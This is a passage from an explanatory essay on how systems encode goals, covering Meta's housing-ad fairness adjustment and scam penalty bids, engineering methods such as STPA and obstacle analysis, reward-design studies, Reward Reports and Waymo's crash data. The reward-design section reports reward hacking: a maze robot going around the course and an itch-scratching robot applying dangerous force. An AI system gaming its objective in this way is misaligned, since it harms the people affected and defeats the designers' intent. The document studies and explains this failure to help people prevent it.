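Some loss of reach may be unavoidable when one group costs more to reach, as in the job ad example. To test whether the loss under VRS was larger than necessary, Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of 36 further comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person.

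In the job example, dividing the $30 budget equally would buy 3,000 views by men and 2,500 by women. Women would still see the ad slightly less than men, but they would gain 500 views and the total would fall by only 8%. An equal split is also easy to explain to an advertiser, who cannot see the adjustments VRS makes.

Imana and colleagues present budget splitting as an incomplete solution. Most advertisers do not know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on protected characteristics, so Meta would have to split the budget itself, using the same estimates as VRS. A system that openly assigned money by race might also face legal challenges that a less explicit adjustment to bids would avoid. Still, the experiment is good evidence that VRS lost more reach than fairness required.

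Platforms could instead stop predicting interest for these ads. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking people which ads about economic opportunities they want, rather than relying on the platform's judgement of relevance. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. Either change would remove the skew that comes from predicted response, but women would still be more expensive to reach if other advertisers kept bidding more for them.

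### Is VRS still in force?

The settlement provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Until then, Meta had to report to the government and to an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse. It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running since that date or still aims for the same targets.

Meta still limits what advertisers can select. Its *Special Ad Categories* guide, updated in May 2026, requires US housing, job and finance ads to be open to all genders and to everyone aged 18 and over. Advertisers cannot target an area with a radius of less than 15 miles or exclude a location. In July 2026, PPC Land reported that Meta was adding a new requirement for these campaigns. But such rules cover the advertiser's choices, and Ali and colleagues found that delivery was skewed even when targeting was neutral. The rules therefore cannot replace VRS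 if Meta has switched it off.

### Charging suspected scammers more

Meta has also used bids to limit fraud. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents in an article reproduced in Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans only those with a probability of at least 95%. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold have to pay more to win an auction, which Meta calls a penalty bid.

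Reuters did not report the formula, but one simple method would be to halve the value of a suspected scammer's ad when ranking it. An ad worth 4 cents in the auction would then be ranked as if it were worth 2. The winner pays the least it needed to win.

| Strongest honest rival | Without a penalty | With the value halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5¢ | Scam ad wins and pays 1.5¢ | Scam ad wins and pays 3¢ |
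| 3¢ | Scam ad wins and pays 3¢ | Honest ad wins and pays 2¢ |

If the platform holds one auction of the first kind for every two of the second, the scam ad appears once instead of three times. The platform's income from the three auctions falls only from 7.5 cents to 7, because the higher price for the remaining scam ad makes up for most of the loss. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that tests after the real policy began showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue. He said the policy was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive.

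### Why fraudsters can afford the penalty

A ban is a constraint, while a penalty bid makes the chance of fraud a weighted factor that an advertiser can overcome by bidding high enough. One argument for the penalty is that fraud models make mistakes, and a wrongful ban could close a small business that depends on Facebook for customers. A penalty also lets the platform act on evidence too weak to justify a ban.

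But 95% is a very demanding threshold for banning an advertiser. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 20 advertisers rated 95% likely to be fraudulent would include about 19 fraudsters and one honest business. The threshold makes sense only if banning the honest business would be as bad as letting all 19 fraudsters continue at a higher price. Meta would also let 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent continue, although about 90 of them would be fraudsters.

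The penalty can also hurt honest advertisers more than fraudulent ones. Suppose an honest shop makes $10 of profit on a $50 order, before advertising, and spends $8 on ads to win each customer. A fraudster spends the same on ads, takes the $50 and sends nothing. If both look suspicious and the penalty doubles their advertising costs to $16, the shop loses $6 on every order and has to stop advertising, while the fraudster still makes $34. The victims receive none of the extra money the platform collects.

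Predicting who will respond to an ad adds to the harm. According to documents reported by Reuters, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest. Someone who has already fallen for one scam may therefore be worth more to the next fraudster in the auction, which partly offsets the penalty.

Meta had other limits on enforcement. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some large spenders kept their accounts after more than 500 strikes. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. That amounts to a revenue constraint within which the team could reduce fraud. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard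 limit.

Meta's rules did not count some scam ads as fraudulent, so penalties and thresholds for fraud could not stop them. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. An internal presentation described the rest as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included ads for fake concert tickets and for jobs at companies that the advertisers only pretended to represent.

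Stone said the documents presented a selective view. Meta had estimated that scams and other banned ads would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Stone called that estimate rough and too inclusive but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. These are signs of real effort, although reports could also have fallen because people had given up reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

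Meta's experience with advertisers from China suggests that stricter enforcement can work quickly. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of revenue from these advertisers that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure. Meta had introduced penalty bids in 2024, but if they applied to these advertisers, they did not prevent the increase.

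### What courts might require

The reporting has led to several lawsuits. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office announced a case on 22 October 2026 in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, accusing Meta of deceiving the public about its efforts against scams. The case was the first by a US state and followed a similar one by Santa Clara County, California. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that three users who say they lost money also sued in September.

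One obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what other people publish. In MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America disputes Meta's claim that the law gives it broad immunity. Rhode Island alleges that Meta helped design fraudulent ads and used its data to find the people most likely to respond. Ali and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a platform with so much influence over who sees an ad might find it harder to present itself as a neutral publisher.

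These claims remain allegations, and a fine may not change Meta's behavior much even if it loses. According to the documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the greatest legal risk. Meta can afford a fine smaller than that income, just as a fraudster can afford a penalty bid. Rhode Island is also asking for a court order, which could require Meta to change how it handles scam ads regardless of lost revenue.

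## Checking and revising an encoded goal

In outside tests, Meta's system for correcting skewed housing ads met its target, but the ads reached fewer people. Someone could have predicted this before launch by asking how the software might meet the target without helping anyone. Engineers have several systematic methods for asking such questions, which can be illustrated with a home thermostat.

Suppose an electricity supplier pays households to let it adjust their air conditioning. When a heatwave pushes evening demand close to what the grid can supply, the supplier sends a request, and each thermostat raises its setting from 24°C to 27°C between 5 pm and 8 pm. The purpose is to prevent a power cut without letting the heat harm anyone.

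### Subgoals and obstacles

In Axel van Lamsweerde's method, engineers start by asking how a system could achieve its purpose. The answers are subgoals, which they keep dividing until they can make a single program, device or person responsible for each one. The subgoals and known facts about the world must together guarantee the original goal.

| Subgoal | Responsible |
|---|---|
| The request reaches every enrolled home by 5 pm | Supplier |
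| The air conditioner uses less power until 8 pm | Thermostat |
| No occupied room goes above 28°C | Thermostat |
| Anyone who needs more cooling cancels the request | Resident |

The last row is an assumption about people, which the supplier can't enforce with code.

Van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier described the next step, obstacle analysis, in 2000. An obstacle to a goal *G* is a condition *O* that could really occur and that, given the known facts *D*, makes the goal fail:

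*O*, *D* ⊢ not *G*

To find obstacles, engineers assume that a subgoal has failed and work backwards to what could have caused it. An occupied room could pass 28°C because the thermostat is in the hall and an upstairs bedroom is three degrees warmer. A resident with dementia might not cancel the request. The request could also fail to save power. If the air conditioner can't cool the house below 29°C, it runs at full power whether it is set to 24°C or 27°C. In such houses this happens on the hottest days, when the grid most needs lower demand.

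Engineers can then prevent an obstacle, weaken the goal, give the job to someone else or plan a repair. Here they could put a sensor in the bedroom, and the supplier could exclude households with a registered medical need. The method depends on someone knowing about warm bedrooms, so it works better when installers and residents take part.

### Commands that are unsafe even when nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every component may work as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back, and then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the command to raise the setting, STPA's four standard questions might give these answers:

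| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The request never arrives and demand stays high |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The bedroom is already at 30°C |
| It comes or ends at the wrong time | Every home returns to 24°C at exactly 8 pm |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The connection drops, so the thermostat never receives the message to end |

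Suppose 10,000 enrolled homes have air conditioners that each draw 3 kilowatts and normally run 60% of the time on a hot evening, for an average total of 18 megawatts. If they all start cooling warm houses at 8 pm, they draw 30 megawatts, and the scheme has created a new peak. None of the four subgoals covers this because they all concern the hours before 8 pm.

The analysts turn each unsafe command into a constraint and look for ways the system could violate it. They might require every request to include an end time, so that a thermostat can restore the setting without a connection. They might also delay each home's return to full cooling by a random time of up to an hour.

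Some constraints conflict. If thermostats override requests to cut cooling in very hot homes, the people there stay cooler, but too many overrides may make the grid fail, and then everyone loses air conditioning. STPA can expose this conflict, but someone still has to decide whose cooling to cut first.

### Recording why each goal exists

Two years later, a new engineer might find that customers complain about thermostats waiting up to an hour after a request ends, and delete the delay. The program would still pass its tests, but the 8 pm peak would return.

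Leveson proposed intent specifications in 2000 to prevent such mistakes. They describe a system at several levels, from its purpose and the principles behind the design down to its required behaviour and its code. Links between levels let a reader move down to see how the system implements a part of the design and up to see why that part is there. The delay would link to the constraint on the evening peak, and from there to the aim of avoiding power cuts. The specification would also record assumptions, such as the hall being within a degree of the warmest bedroom, so that someone could test them later.

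Leveson developed the approach partly through work on TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. The effort of keeping the record current throughout a product's life is easier to justify for aircraft than for a cheap thermostat. For a small product, a page giving the reason for each threshold would prevent the worst mistakes.

### How well experts write objectives

People who write objectives professionally often get them wrong, even on simple tasks. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning write a reward function.

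The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The experts assigned a reward to each of four states and chose a learning algorithm. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked. Nearly all the experts used something more elaborate, and 53% chose a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts.

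One expert gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best strategy under these rewards was to stay at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 on most steps and never eating, even though the numbers look like a sensible ranking of the states. Booth and colleagues found that most experts, including this one, rated how good each state was, while the algorithm maximised the total reward over time. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards add up.

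Experts could also miss a reward function's failures by testing it only on easy layouts. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

Twenty-two experts tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, but 15 of them had rejected another that did much better with some standard algorithm. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, changing only how heavily the algorithm discounted later rewards produced an almost unrelated ranking of them. A company that replaces its learning algorithm should therefore test its old reward function again. The experts had only an hour and many were students, so practitioners with more time might do better. But a street is also far more complicated than the grid the experts worked with.

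### Scoring a reward function before training

Training a system to find out what its reward function encourages is slow. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose checking first whether the function ranks outcomes as a person would. Their example is a car that scores 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth averages

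0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

The reward function therefore ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The four options form six pairs, and the person and the function agree on five. With no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

(5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Every pair counts equally, so a function that accepts a crash in every ten trips can still score 0.67, which looks fairly good. Reading the list of disagreements is safer than relying on the score alone.

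Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better behaviour 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% with the score and a chart of the disagreements. They also found the work less demanding with this help. But the ranking they received came from the task's own performance measure, so it was more reliable than a real person's preferences might be. The recorded times also left out the time needed to produce a ranking.

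In a second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder job of setting weights from scratch. Each person tuned eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Craft trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the six people who saw the score and 20% for the five who did not. With groups this small, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without.

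Software can use the score too. Ma and colleagues used it to discard their less promising machine-written racing rewards before spending computing time on training.

Automating reward design increases the need for an outside check. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise reward functions. These rewards typically beat human-written ones on benchmark scores, but two of the researchers also watched how the trained robots behaved. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine robots earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural movement, but that much force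 is reason enough to reject the scratching robot.

One way to catch such behaviour is to keep some tests out of the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a study in which 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simplified driving. The researchers judged the results against seven criteria they had deliberately left out of the reward, counting violations such as colliding, leaving the track or stopping.

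### Reward Reports

A check before launch cannot show how people will respond to a system once they live with it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that designers keep revising after launch. A Reward Report has six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, when, and how to reach them.
2. Optimisation intent: the purpose, the measures in the reward, other measures for oversight, and known failures.
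3. Institutional interface: who is affected and how they can contest a decision.
4. Implementation: how designers set and scaled the reward, and where the data comes from.
5. Evaluation: the tests, and how far they apply to real use.
6. Maintenance: dates for review, events that trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes.

The thermostat's supplier might record power saved as its main measure, with cancelled requests and heat-related emergency calls as oversight measures. It could review the report every spring, and sooner if more than 10% of households cancel a request. A group of residents might also have the right to demand an audit.

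A companion white paper, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, links four design choices to four risks.

| Choice | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow of information | A car that looks too far ahead crawls along to prepare for junctions miles away |
| What earns a reward | Reward hacking | A robot goes around a maze instead of through it |
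| Which information to leave out | Regulatory capture | A fleet ignores pedestrians' gaze, and cities redesign streets to suit its sensors |
| How several learning systems interact | Goodhart's law | Trading programs react to one another and cause a market crash before regulators can step in |

Some of these labels fit poorly. "Inappropriate flow", for instance, refers to information passing between people or organisations that should not share it, so it does not describe a slow car well. The choices are still a useful checklist, especially the third, because a list of reward terms would not show what the designers left out. The white paper also recommends that designers record the alternatives they rejected, so that a court or regulator can ask whether a safer one was available.

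Companies show little sign of having adopted Reward Reports. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* includes four examples, covering a Meta chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. Its authors compiled the chatbot report after corresponding with the chatbot's designers. Researchers have taken some interest, and *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents the reports as a model for tracking systems after launch. But no carmaker, grid operator or advertising platform appears to have published one.

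The European Union's AI Act requires parts of the same information. Providers of high-risk systems must document what a system is designed to optimise for, along with the main design choices and assumptions. The Act's high-risk list includes targeted job advertising and safety components in electricity supply, while separate vehicle rules cover most of what a self-driving car does. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses. The documents are for authorities, so the public may never see them.

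Canada's rules for automated decisions by the federal government focus more on results. The version that Shen and colleagues examined requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish how well a system meets its programme's objectives. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving self-driving cars to the federal government, but they do not have to explain what the cars optimise.

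### Measuring safety by injuries

The best check after launch is to measure the purpose with something the system doesn't optimise. California's evaluators looked at emissions when batteries were being run to cut bills, and auditors of housing ads looked at who saw them. For self-driving cars, one such measure is the injury rate, because a planner works with collisions predicted over the next few seconds, not with reports filed after a crash.

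Waymo publishes the largest set of figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
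| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Miles driven measure exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. If crashes were counted without accounting for miles, a growing fleet would seem to become more dangerous every year. At the rate for human drivers, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182 over that distance, regardless of who was at fault.

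Finding human driving comparable to Waymo's is harder because crash rates vary by city. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. Waymo therefore uses local benchmarks, excludes motorways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

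People also fail to report many crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor contact. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to 74%, but the conclusion would be the same. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so those comparisons probably make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

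A confidence interval shows how much of a result could be due to chance. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against 58 expected from human drivers. Such a small count can vary a lot by chance, so the confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, which are much more common, the interval is narrower, at about 79% to 85%. Both intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is greater.

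Counting minor bumps and serious crashes equally would be a poor measure of harm, because minor bumps are so common. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

The type of crash also helps engineers decide what to change. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues first divided crashes into 11 types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. In the latest data, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below. A cautious car can do less about an inattentive driver behind it, although the rear-end figure doesn't show which vehicle hit the other.

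### An outside check and its limits

Waymo has a stake in these results, so an outside analysis is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

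The close match on injuries is good evidence that Waymo's advantage is real. The results for individual cities are less consistent. Waymo had 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco but 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. IIHS also had to rely on mileage that Waymo chose to disclose. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Both comparisons use ordinary drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Being safer than these drivers is worthwhile, but British law will require self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent drivers, who crash less often than average. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo covered, based on the American average of a little over one per 100 million miles.

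The crash rate leaves out harm that doesn't involve a collision with a Waymo car. To match police data, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, so if a Waymo car stopped suddenly and made two other cars collide, the crash would not count. Driving past a stopped school bus or delaying an ambulance would not count either. A company could improve its crash rate while its cars did both more often, so it needs to measure them separately.

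A company can also change how it calculates the rate. Waymo's release notes (2025) record changes to the data and methods and link to earlier versions. The notes are much like the log in a Reward Report, but they cover the measurement rather than the goals encoded in the car.

### Safety cases

Engineers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with a claim, such as "these thermostats do not expose residents to dangerous heat", divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. Claims about the bedroom would rest on the obstacle analysis and on temperature readings from real homes. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready for the road, and uses their crash rates to check that judgment afterwards.

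The format makes gaps easier to see, but people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A safety case is better if it states what evidence would prove it wrong and if an independent reviewer has the time and data to look for that evidence. The operator should reopen the argument when a monitored measure crosses its limit, as a trigger reopens a Reward Report.

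### Who should be able to change a goal

Monitoring achieves little if the people who see a problem can't do anything about it. The Austin school district, for example, had good evidence that Waymo's cars were passing its buses but no authority to take the cars off the road.

Gilbert and colleagues want trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use Reward Reports, and courts to treat them as evidence of what designers knew. They also hope designers will become more like civil engineers, whom public authorities certify before letting them design bridges. Certification would give an engineer some standing to refuse to set a dangerous weight, but it would not by itself settle whose interests the weight should serve.

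Whether a company needs outside approval to change an encoded goal should depend on who bears the risk. A company should be free to make its system more cautious, provided that it records the change and checks for side effects such as blocked roads. It should need approval to accept more danger to other people or to replace the measure by which outsiders judge it. Requiring approval for every change would be a mistake, because engineers may need to repair a dangerous fault within hours, and having a regulator review each adjustment would delay repairs as well as mistakes.

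In the thermostat scheme, residents could cancel any request. The supplier could shorten a request or lower the maximum temperature, unless doing so threatened the grid. Raising the maximum from 28°C to 30°C would need the energy regulator's consent, with advice from public health officials. The regulator should also decide in advance which homes keep their cooling when there isn't enough power for all of them, because nobody can consult residents fairly once a shortage has begun.
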